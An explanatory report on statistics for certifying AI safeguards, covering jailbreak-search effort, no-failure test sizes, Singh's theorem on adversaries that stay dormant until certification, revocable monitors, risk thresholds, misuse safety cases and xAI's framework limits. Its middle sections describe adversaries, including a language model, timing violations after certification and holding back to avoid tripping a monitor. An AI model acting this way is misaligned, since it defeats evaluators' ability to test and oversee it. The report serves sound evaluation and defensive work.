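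The same reasoning applies when nobody succeeds. If attackers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, the 1,736 hours of unsuccessful attacks on Anthropic's production classifiers imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 579 hours on average. But the rate may not be constant, because a hundred people working for 17 hours each may never reach the ideas that one person would have after several months. The hours are also uncertain. For Anthropic's first bounty, Sharma and colleagues calibrated their estimate of the hours on participants' own reports, which they warn may overstate the time spent.

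### Effort or a rate

The effort needed to find an attack is a better measure than the average attack success rate (ASR) when one reusable attack would do most of the damage, because the average can be low even if such an attack exists. Evaluators can also compare effort, in hours or dollars, directly with an attacker's likely resources. Needing seven hours of expert work would deter a casual user, but not a funded group.

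However, effort measures how hard an attack is to find, and using it afterwards can take almost no work. AISI's 10-minute result is an example, since someone else had already found the attack. Once an attack is public, the hours it took to find no longer protect the system, and only a patch will help. Developers also can't use effort to estimate how many harmful responses ordinary users will get. For that, they need a rate measured on realistic requests. Measuring a rate on thousands of requests also makes it much easier to tell whether a new version is slightly worse than the old one.

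Like an ASR, a figure in hours needs to be reported with the searcher's skill and tools, the attacks already known, the criterion for success and the number of separate searches. Several independent searches of one system would take more work than one, but they would show how much the time varies. If each team also kept searching after its first success, the overlap between the teams' lists of attacks would allow a capture–recapture estimate.

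## What a passed test can certify

A regulator who wants to limit a system's failure rate can require it to complete a set number of independent trials without a failure. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how many trials are needed for 95% confidence. The table gives the exact numbers for 95% and 99% confidence, and for a test that allows one failure.

| Claim about the failure rate | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure allowed, 95% confidence |
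|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 trials | 459 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

The tester has to decide how many failures to allow before starting. If the tester sees one failure in 299 trials and then extends the test to 473, the system gets a second chance to pass. This raises the chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes from 5% to 7.6%.

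A system also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. With a limit of 1 in 100, a system with a failure rate of 1 in 200 passes the 299-trial test only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,800.

### Rates too low to test

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, described the limits of this method for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

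They also examined two shortcuts. The first extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. For six test programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The second shortcut is to run three separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testers can't confirm independence when failures are this rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Developers who stack several detectors face the same problem.

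Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the observer's prior beliefs. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no prior view of its failure rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. The observer can be confident of a million hours after such a short test only if they were nearly that confident before it.

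A good track record adds limited evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the observer again had no prior view, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining this record with a clean test helps, but not enough to support the lowest failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises the same difficulty.

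None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, which shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides that a result is correct, which in red teaming is the judge. Three million automated prompts without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. But a judge that raises one false alarm per 10,000 harmless responses would raise 300 in such a test, and people would have to check each one.

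### A certificate in two stages

Laws that require AI systems to have an acceptable level of risk rarely give a number. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that would require one. In the first stage, a public authority sets and publishes δ, the highest acceptable failure rate. It also sets and publishes ε, the range of variation in the input, such as different phrasing or sensor noise, within which the system must keep working.

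In the second stage, the developer tests the system against both. The method comes from image recognition and needs no access to the model's internals:

1. The tester draws a random sample of inputs that the system classifies correctly, such as pictures in which it detects a pedestrian.
2. For each input, the tester generates random variations within ε and records the highest confidence score that the system gives to any wrong answer.
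3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the tester rescales them and checks again.
4. From the fitted normal curve, the tester calculates the probability that a variation would make the system fail.
5. The tester averages these probabilities over all the sampled inputs and adds an error margin. The system passes only if the total is no higher than δ.

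The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the observed average by more than √(ln(1/α) / 2n) with probability at most α. The inequality holds for any distribution of the values, but a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 14,979 inputs, compared with 299 trials in the no-failure test. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many inputs.

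Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system, a δ of one in a billion per operating hour and a confidence level of 99%. Even if δ applied to each image, a looser requirement, the test would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images under Hoeffding's inequality, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images per second. The braking case is a proof of concept without measured results, and it has the same problem that Butler and Finelli described. The scheme is more realistic for a δ of a few percent.

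The method's reliance on a normal distribution is another weakness. When testers add random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often fail the check in step 3, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. Levy and Perl report that the estimates can still be accurate. In one comparison, the method estimated a model's robustness at 94.44% when the exact figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for a limit of 5% or 10%, but it does not support a claim of one in a billion, which depends on a part of the curve far beyond anything the tester sampled.

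Separating the two stages is the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on this particular statistical method. An authority could fix δ and the range of inputs, then accept a simple test with no failures as evidence.

### Why attackers break the link between test and use

The measured rate carries over to deployment only if test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Levy and Perl state that the certified rate no longer applies if conditions change materially, and they exclude malicious attacks.

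A system's overall failure rate is the sum of its failure rates under different conditions, each weighted by how often the condition occurs. Suppose a camera system works in clear weather 90% of the time, in rain 9% and in strong glare 1%, with failure rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%. The overall rate, which is the one certified, is 0.068%. But an attacker can control how often glare occurs. Shining a light into the camera every time raises the failure rate to 5%, more than 70 times the certified figure, without any change to the system.

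If testers know about the glare, they can certify the system under the worst condition instead of the average one. But an attacker can also choose when to act, and might wait until the test is over. In the same way, cars with defeat devices met emissions limits under test and exceeded them on the road.

### Singh's theorem

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm a patient adversary of this kind can do. The adversary may be an outsider who can influence what the system reads, so the result doesn't require a deceptive model. It has five premises:

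1. While the adversary is dormant, everything the evaluator can observe has exactly the same joint distribution as it would for an unattacked, or clean, system. Matching the average failure rate isn't enough.
2. The adversary learns of the certificate before its next chance to act.
3. The certificate is irrevocable, and nobody uses later results to restrict the system.
4. The adversary keeps its access, and when it acts, each trial fails with probability v. A clean system would fail with a lower probability, c.
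5. The evaluator certifies a clean system with probability at least 1 − γ.

If the certificate permits H further trials, then

expected excess failures = H × (v − c) × Pr[a clean system gets the certificate] ≥ H × (v − c) × (1 − γ)

The proof compares two copies of the system, one clean and one with a dormant adversary:

1. By the first premise, the two copies can have identical test results, and the evaluator's random choices can also be the same for both. The evaluator therefore certifies both at the same moment or neither.
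2. If neither gets a certificate, the adversary stays dormant and there are no excess failures.
3. If both do, the adversary starts to act. Each later trial then fails with probability v instead of c, which adds v − c expected failures per trial and H × (v − c) in total.
4. Multiplying by the probability that a clean system gets the certificate gives the result.

Suppose a certificate permits 10,000 uses, a clean system fails 0.1% of the time, an active adversary raises that to 20%, and the evaluator certifies 95% of clean systems. The expected excess over a clean system's failures is 10,000 × 0.199 × 0.95, or about 1,890. This excess is the same after 299 test trials as after three million, because the formula doesn't include the number of trials. A stricter test reduces the excess only if it rejects more clean systems.

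The timing of the certificate does matter if testing and use share a fixed total of n trials. If a clean system gets its certificate at trial S, the adversary can cause an expected v × E[max(n − S, 0)] failures after certification. With n = 40 and v = 90%, an evaluator who always certifies clean systems at trial 10 allows 27 expected failures, while one who always certifies them at trial 35 allows 4.5. Waiting until trial 40 reduces this to zero, but the adversary can still cause as many failures as before in the H uses that follow.

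The theorem is consistent with the statistics of the test. An evaluator who limits false certificates to 5% guarantees that a system whose failure rate is too high during the test will pass at most 5% of the time. The adversary keeps the rate low during the test, so the certificate is correct about the period it covers.

The first premise is hard to meet, and the evaluator may notice an adversary that leaves traces during the test. But an attacker who has a working jailbreak can easily meet it by not using the jailbreak until after release. The fourth premise is more doubtful for a commercial service, because the provider may ban the attacker or patch the weakness.

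### Trial budgets and experiments

Singh also calculates how many trials a tighter claim about the test period itself would require. In one robot simulation, the reference failure rate was 45%. An evaluator would need about 22,942 trials on average to certify a system at that rate 95% of the time and wrongly certify one at 46% only 0.625% of the time. The budget was 40 trials. The requirement is far higher than the 299 trials in the first table because the two rates are similar, and a test that allows no failures can't distinguish them when even an acceptable system often fails. Halving the margin between the rates roughly quadruples the number of trials.

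The main experiment used a simulated banking agent. All 48 test histories ended in a certificate, and Singh continued each one twice for four tasks, once with an active adversary and once without. With the adversary, the agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks. Without the adversary, it violated none in 191 tasks, and the remaining task timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the adversary added an average of 1.98 violations per four-task continuation, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

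The formula predicts about two, but that agreement isn't independent evidence, because the 50% active failure rate comes from the same data. In the experiment, the adversary was still effective after certification, so the fourth premise can hold in practice.

In a separate simulation of cooperating robots, the robots' planned movements brought them too close together in 34 of 36 episodes after certification. The certification test was deliberately lax. It only had to exclude a failure rate of 88%, and three episodes without a failure were enough to pass.

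Hiding the certificate weakens the second premise but may not help much. A language model acting as the adversary received only noisy hints about whether the test was over. Its average estimate of the probability that it was past certification was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. The difference is uncertain, because under the least favourable treatment of missing results it shrinks to 0.28 and its interval includes zero. But even with random hints, the adversary caused violations after certification.

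Singh, the preprint's sole author, hasn't released the code or the records of individual runs, so outsiders can't yet check the experimental figures. The theorem doesn't depend on those figures, and its proof is short enough to check by hand.

### Certificates that an evaluator can revoke

An evaluator can remove the third premise by watching the system after release and keeping the power to stop it. Checking the results repeatedly with an ordinary significance test would eventually raise a false alarm on almost any system. Singh's monitor avoids this with a running score. It needs a reference rate, p₀, that is at least as high as a clean system's failure rate, and a set of H higher rates, rⱼ, spaced evenly between p₀ and 1. After t trials with K failures,

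score = the average over all rⱼ of (rⱼ / p₀)ᴷ × ((1 − rⱼ) / (1 − p₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ

Each term in the score compares how likely the results are at the higher rate with how likely they are at p₀. The score starts at 1, and the evaluator permanently stops the system if the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. For a clean system, the score doesn't rise on average. Because it also can't be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 and the evaluator wrongly stops the system is at most 5% over the whole deployment, however often the evaluator checks.

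The monitor also limits the damage. For H of at least 8, the number of failures beyond p₀ per trial can't exceed

√(½ × H × (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀) / 4p₀)) + 1

The limit holds even if the adversary can see the score. With p₀ = 22.5% and α = 5%, it is about 22 excess failures in 100 trials and 257 in 10,000. Without monitoring, an adversary with an active failure rate of 88% would cause about 66 excess failures in 100 trials and 6,550 in 10,000. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, H, so the limit per trial shrinks as the deployment gets longer.

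The range of alternative rates matters because a monitor that compares p₀ only with a rate of 88% would treat a steady rate of 50% as closer to p₀ than to 88%, and would probably never stop the system. In Singh's calculations for 100 trials, the best possible adversary causes 35.2 excess failures under this simpler monitor and 13.7 under the full one.

Singh tested both monitors on the banking agent in 48 deployments of up to 24 tasks. The adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its score.

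| | Violations per deployment | Tasks run |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 12.00 | 24.00 |
| Full monitor | 3.81 | 12.21 |

The full monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments, and the simpler one allowed 4.71 violations. Neither raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an active adversary.

Much of the 68% drop in violations came from running fewer tasks. At the original rate of one violation per two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. The remaining drop, from 6.1 to 3.81, came from a lower rate per task, perhaps because the adversary held back to avoid setting off the monitor. For legitimate users, this means about half of the work doesn't get done.

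The guarantee also depends on the evaluator seeing every failure. If the live detector has a recall of 50%, the limit applies only to the half of failures it catches. An adversary who can choose failures that the detector misses may never raise the score.

### Claims before release and after it

A passed test is evidence about the particular system tested, the inputs or attacks used, and the period of testing. Any broader claim needs more evidence, some of which can come only after release.

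| Claim | Evidence available before release | Work needed after release |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails less than once in 1,000 trials under the test conditions | 2,995 independent trials without a failure, and a judge with known recall | A new test if the system changes |
| It fails as rarely in ordinary use | The same test on a random sample of realistic inputs | Checks that the mix of inputs hasn't changed |
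| It fails less than once in a billion hours | Testing alone can't support this | Experience from very large numbers of copies, which may still be too little |
| It resists attackers who adapt | A failure rate against the attackers in the test | Monitoring for new attacks, with the power to patch the system or cut off access |
| Nobody is waiting for the certificate before attacking | No test can support this if Singh's premises hold | Monitoring with revocation, or removal of the attacker's access |

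An expiry date reduces H and so limits the damage under each certificate. A retest on a known date adds little, since the adversary can go dormant again during it. Unpredictable inspections are better, because any trial in which the adversary is active might then count against the system.

Monitoring also can't replace prevention when one failure would be catastrophic, because Singh's limit allows many failures before the system stops. The developer then has to restrict what the system can do, or have someone check each dangerous action before it takes effect.

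## Choosing an acceptable failure rate

A test can show that a failure rate is probably below a limit, but somebody has to choose the limit first. The right limit depends on how often people will try to misuse the system and how much harm each success would do. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a system attacked ten times a year would fail about once a century, while a system attacked ten million times a year would fail about 10,000 times a year.

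### From failure rate to risk

For a model behind a detector, the residual risk over a year follows from two multiplications:

expected successes = malicious attempts × detector miss rate × chance that the model complies

residual risk = expected successes × average harm per success

Suppose a company expects 10,000 malicious attempts a year, and the model complies with 20% of the attacks that reach it. Without a detector, 2,000 attacks would succeed. If the company tolerates at most one success a year on average, the detector may miss one attack in 2,000, or 0.05%, so it needs a recall of 99.95%. By the rule of three, the company would have to test the detector on about 6,000 independent attacks without a miss to show this.

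As with stacked detectors, the two layers may fail together, so the 20% has to be measured on attacks that the detector missed. If the model complied with 60% of those, the expected number of successes would be three.

If successes average one a year and are independent, there is still a 26% chance of two or more in any year. To be 95% sure of no more than one, the company would need an average of about 0.36 a year. That lowers the permitted miss rate to 0.018% and lengthens the test to about 16,900 attacks. In practice, successes may come in clusters, because one person with a universal jailbreak can get hundreds of answers.

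### Which uncertainty dominates

The table changes one input at a time. The last column gives the number of attacks that, with no recorded misses, would support the limit of one success a year.

| Change | Expected successes a year | Clean attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (10,000 attempts, 0.05% missed, 20% compliance) | 1 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 attempts | 0.1 | 600 |
| 100,000 attempts | 10 | 60,000 |
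| 10% compliance | 0.5 | 3,000 |
| 100% compliance | 5 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% missed, because the judge in the test overlooked half the misses | 2 | 12,000 |
| 10% missed, because attackers adapted | 200 | This detector would fail |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the input that could be wrong by the largest factor matters most. The true compliance rate is at most five times the estimate, because it can't exceed 100%. The number of attempts has no such limit. The estimated miss rate is so low that the true rate could be 2,000 times higher, and an adaptive attacker will try to raise it.

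In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts how much AI would change each part of one cyberattack scenario. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage, than about probabilities of success. When choosing an acceptable failure rate for a well-tested detector, the least certain inputs are therefore likely to be the number of attempts and the severity of the damage.

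*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines the uncertainties using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from its plausible range and calculates the resulting risk. Suppose the company's 95% ranges extend a factor of ten either side of its estimate for attempts, three for the miss rate and two for compliance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for expected successes extends a factor of about 14 either side. Learning the exact compliance rate would reduce that factor only to 13, while learning the exact number of attempts would reduce it to just under four. This company would therefore narrow the range more by studying its logs than by running more test prompts to measure compliance.

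### Five ways to justify a limit

The calculation started from a tolerance of one success a year, and that number needs a justification of its own.

An absolute limit on risk is the most direct. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The argument for such a limit has three premises:

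1. Society would accept this level of risk in return for the activity.
2. Whoever set the limit had the authority to do so.
3. Evaluators can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit.

The premise about society's acceptance is weak even outside AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few systematically analyzed costs and benefits. The premise about estimation is weaker still for AI, which has little incident data and faces attackers as well as random faults. An absolute limit also needs a stated period and scope. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit AI companies, but note that a biological weapon could take several years to develop and would then fall outside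 that period.

Many industries add a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Above an upper limit, the activity may not go ahead. Below it, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Often there is also a lower limit, below which this duty ends. ALARP assumes that people can agree on what is practicable and that affordable safer options exist. Critics call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. A more serious problem for AI is that a developer with no affordable way to reduce a large risk could satisfy ALARP by doing nothing, so the upper limit is essential.

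Weighing expected cost against benefit can give a different answer from ALARP. Suppose a second detector costs $2 million a year and would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm. It would fail a cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company would probably have to install it, because the cost is only a third higher than the benefit. Cost-benefit analysis assumes that one unit can measure both harms and benefits, and that gains to some people can justify losses to others. The people harmed by AI misuse may never have used the product. Maritime regulators borrowed from aviation an acceptable ratio of benefit to deaths, using company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances.

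A developer can instead argue that its system adds no risk beyond what already exists. This "marginal risk" argument assumes that misusers could get equivalent help elsewhere, and that the existing risk is the right baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, the developer's previous model or its competitors' models, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a baseline includes the models competitors are expected to release, each company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Small increases also compound. If ten successive releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%.

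A wide permitted margin can also weaken the comparison between an AI system and the process it replaces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI model replaced one of two people scoring government tenders. Reviewers were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases with the AI and 3.0% without it, a difference of less than one case in the 200 tested. The tolerance was 5%. If that means five percentage points above the rate without the AI, inconsistency could have risen from 3% to 8% and still counted as no worse.

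The remaining option is to require that an attack take more than a set amount of effort, such as 500 hours of expert work. This assumes that attackers give up when an attack takes more effort than they are willing to spend, that the red team searched at least as well as attackers would, and that nobody shares a finished attack. The last assumption is the weakest, as AISI showed when it used an already public attack to achieve a break in 10 minutes. Setting a minimum effort also requires estimating how many attackers it would stop, because hours don't measure harm.

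For severe harms, an absolute ceiling combined with ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable") has the strongest case. The ceiling rules out a risk that is easy to create but hard to reduce, and ALARP stops a developer from treating the ceiling as a target. The marginal-risk argument can help estimate how much harm a release would add, but it can't show that the total is acceptable.

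### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds, but for different purposes. A company would define a tolerable level of risk, model how particular abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. It would then base its decisions mainly on capability tests. The risk threshold would help it set the capability threshold, alongside expert judgement and safe design principles.

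The case for risk thresholds is that they concern what society cares about, whereas ability is only a proxy for it. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. And a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for the company to decide, once it has seen the results, that the risk was acceptable after all.

Koessler and colleagues argue against relying on risk thresholds alone because risk estimates are too unreliable. A strict rule would also reward a company for producing low estimates, and the estimates are uncertain enough to make that easy. Capability tests have much narrower margins of error. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates improved.

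Murray and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. But they too advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, so the practical disagreement is small.

Levy and Perl argue that the public should choose the acceptable failure rate, because the choice is a value judgement that engineers can't derive from a system's behaviour. They compare it to setting a speed limit, which doesn't make every driver below it safe. Society accepts the remaining accidents in exchange for mobility. An acceptable failure rate for AI would make a similar trade-off explicit, and the people affected could contest it. Levy and Perl note that for some uses, such as emergency triage, no earlier consensus exists, so the public process would have to create one.

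Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set risk thresholds, since outsiders bear much of the harm. Public input is not yet routine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider at 0% for how it defined its risk tolerance and found no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept.

The main difference is how binding the number should be. Levy and Perl want a system to pass or fail against it, while Koessler and colleagues want it to be one consideration among several. Both can be right if they are applied to different numbers. An estimate of total risk that could be wrong by a factor of 14 is a poor basis for an automatic decision. But a public body could set the tolerable harm, publish its assumptions about the number of attempts and the severity of harm, and derive the maximum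 miss rate a detector can have and still pass.

### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices to cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise expected annual harm by more than a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

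1. The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one identified route.
2. With the safeguards in place and the developer following its procedures, the added risk along that route stays below T.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

To gather evidence for the second claim, a red team first tries to get answers to a set of requests that represents the route. The developer records how long each member spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they get answered. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer tells them but leaves their account open, and adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures. Red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, earn bonuses for success, and hold no shares in the developer.

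The developer then converts the delay into harm. In each scenario,

expected annual harm = a × D × average of p(t)

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, and p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t. The average runs over the amounts of time that attackers are willing to spend. The added risk is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm with no assistant. (The preprint's formula for the no-assistant case contains the unprotected assistant's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

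Suppose, to simplify, that there are 100 attempts a year. In 80 of them the attacker gives up after one month, and in the other 20 after six months. Work that would take one month with an unprotected assistant takes six months with a protected one, because evading the safeguards adds five months.

| Scenario | Chance of success after one month | After six months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
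| No assistant | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 10% | 2.8 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |

With safeguards, an attacker who spends six months makes only one month's progress, so the chance of success falls from 10% to 1%. If each success causes $50 million of harm, the assistant adds $135 million of expected harm a year without safeguards and $5 million with them. If the threshold T is $10 million, the safeguarded assistant passes.

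A published jailbreak that removed the delay would bring the added harm back towards $135 million. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after release, and require the developer to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a forecast that the risk will exceed T. In their simulation, which uses example values, each attempt is slow, so the risk takes three months to exceed T after a universal jailbreak appears. They call the one-month period arbitrary, and acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly.

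The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. In Murray and colleagues' models of nine cyberattack scenarios, AI also increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack. If an assistant attracts people who would never have tried without it, *a* rises, and a calculation that keeps it fixed will understate the risk. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. Expert assessment is the only evidence for many of the supporting claims. The case is still better than an attack success rate (ASR) alone, because a critic can challenge a particular number and recalculate the result.

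### Comparing the upper bound with the limit

A teaching example from Lee, Zhu and colleagues shows a common mistake. An organisation with a risk threshold of 0.25 approves a system because its estimated risk score, based on testing and field data, is 0.18. The example gives no confidence interval, so nobody can tell whether the true value is also below the threshold. The same paper does ask for confidence bounds elsewhere.

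Suppose the score is the share of test cases that failed. If 9 of 50 cases fail, the score is 0.18 with a Wilson interval of 0.10 to 0.31, so the system's true failure rate could easily be over the limit. If 36 of 200 cases fail, the score is still 0.18, but the interval is 0.13 to 0.24 and the system passes.

The remedy is to approve the system only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is no higher than the limit. Levy and Perl build this rule into their certificate. The rule also removes the incentive to take a small sample, which Webber noted for recall estimates, because a smaller sample makes it harder to pass.

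The rule should cover the whole risk calculation as well as the miss rate. In the earlier example with three uncertain inputs, a central estimate of one success a year has an upper bound of about 14. Multiplying the three worst cases would give 60, which is too pessimistic because independent inputs are unlikely to all be that bad at once. To keep the upper bound at one success a year, the central estimate would have to be about 0.07.

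An upper bound accounts only for the uncertainty included in its calculation. If the ranges leave out a new kind of attack, the true risk can be far above the bound. But adding a large safety margin for everything unknown can make an evaluation too cautious, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

### False refusals and unequal harms

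A stricter detector cut-off, which trades fewer misses for more false refusals, is worthwhile if

successes prevented × harm per success > extra false refusals × cost per refusal

In the case with 10,000 attempts and 20% compliance, reducing the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.05% prevents one successful attack a year. Suppose it also causes a million extra false refusals, each of which costs a user $1 in lost time. The change is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than $1 million of harm. That threshold would justify the change for an attack on a power grid but not for a single scam email.

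Averaging the harm from refusals across all users can hide who is harmed most. Security staff and virologists send many of the harmless requests that look most dangerous, and refusing those requests may slow work on defences. Clymer and colleagues mention giving verified researchers access to abilities that other users don't get. A developer could then keep a strict cut-off for the public without applying it to those researchers.

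Harms of different severity also need different limits. In the following example, the developer tolerates $1 million of expected harm a year from each of two kinds of misuse.

| | Scam messages | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the model complies | 50% | 20% |
| Harm per success | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Expected harm with no detector | $50 million | $1 billion |
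| Highest acceptable miss rate | 2% | 0.1% |

A single limit of 1% across all attempts would allow 1,010 misses. A detector could miss all 1,000 ransomware attempts, stop nearly all the scams, and still pass with $1 billion of expected harm. Applying the 0.1% limit to both kinds of attempt would prevent this, but the detector would then block more harmless messages to reduce scam losses that were already tolerable.

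Separate limits still have to add up to an acceptable total. Levy and Perl propose a risk budget, which divides the total permitted failure rate among conditions according to how often each occurs. For misuse, the developer would also have to weight each share by severity. When the harms are measured in the same unit, a regulator can set one limit on their sum. US space launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, but a combined limit of 100 in a million replaced them.

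Expected harm may also be the wrong measure for very large accidents, because it treats one disaster that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some regulators are stricter about disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the permitted yearly probability is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and one in ten million for one that kills 100. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely, so the permitted number of expected deaths falls by a factor of ten.

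## Thresholds in company policies, standards and law

Companies' safety frameworks, voluntary guidance and laws set limits on the risk from AI systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 developers with published frameworks in 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that drew on these frameworks.

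Most of the frameworks describe dangerous abilities in words and leave the company to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Few limit how often a safeguard may fail. One that did came from xAI, which makes the Grok models.

### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" before it could be deployed. The queries came from an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The framework also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

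The framework didn't specify what would happen if a model exceeded either limit. It allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. According to the commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI wrote that the MASK results for its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concerns because the company didn't expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant. The commentary objects that the MASK limit had no exception for coding models. It adds that xAI didn't report whether it had met the 1-in-20 limit.

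xAI (2025) kept both limits in the December 2025 version, but xAI (2026) removed them from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. The company now decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. It bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. The framework gives no figure for the acceptable risk or for the margin, and doesn't explain why the old limits went.

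xAI now states more clearly what happens if a model fails. It commits to developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it may restrict features or users, or repeat the assessment. But xAI has not published a limit, so an outsider who saw all the test results still couldn't tell whether a model should have failed.

### What 1 in 20 permits

Any company or regulator that writes a numerical rule will face the same choices xAI faced with its old limit. If a tester sends each of 1,000 restricted queries once, that limit allows up to 49 answers. At that rate, 10,000 attempts a year would produce nearly 500 answers. xAI didn't explain why that would be acceptable.

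The rule didn't specify how many times the tester should try each query. If a model just reaches the limit by answering an average of 5% of queries on one attempt, the share it answers at least once in 100 attempts depends on how the chance of an answer varies between queries.

| How the 5% arises | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The model always answers one query in 20 and never answers the rest | 5% | 5% |
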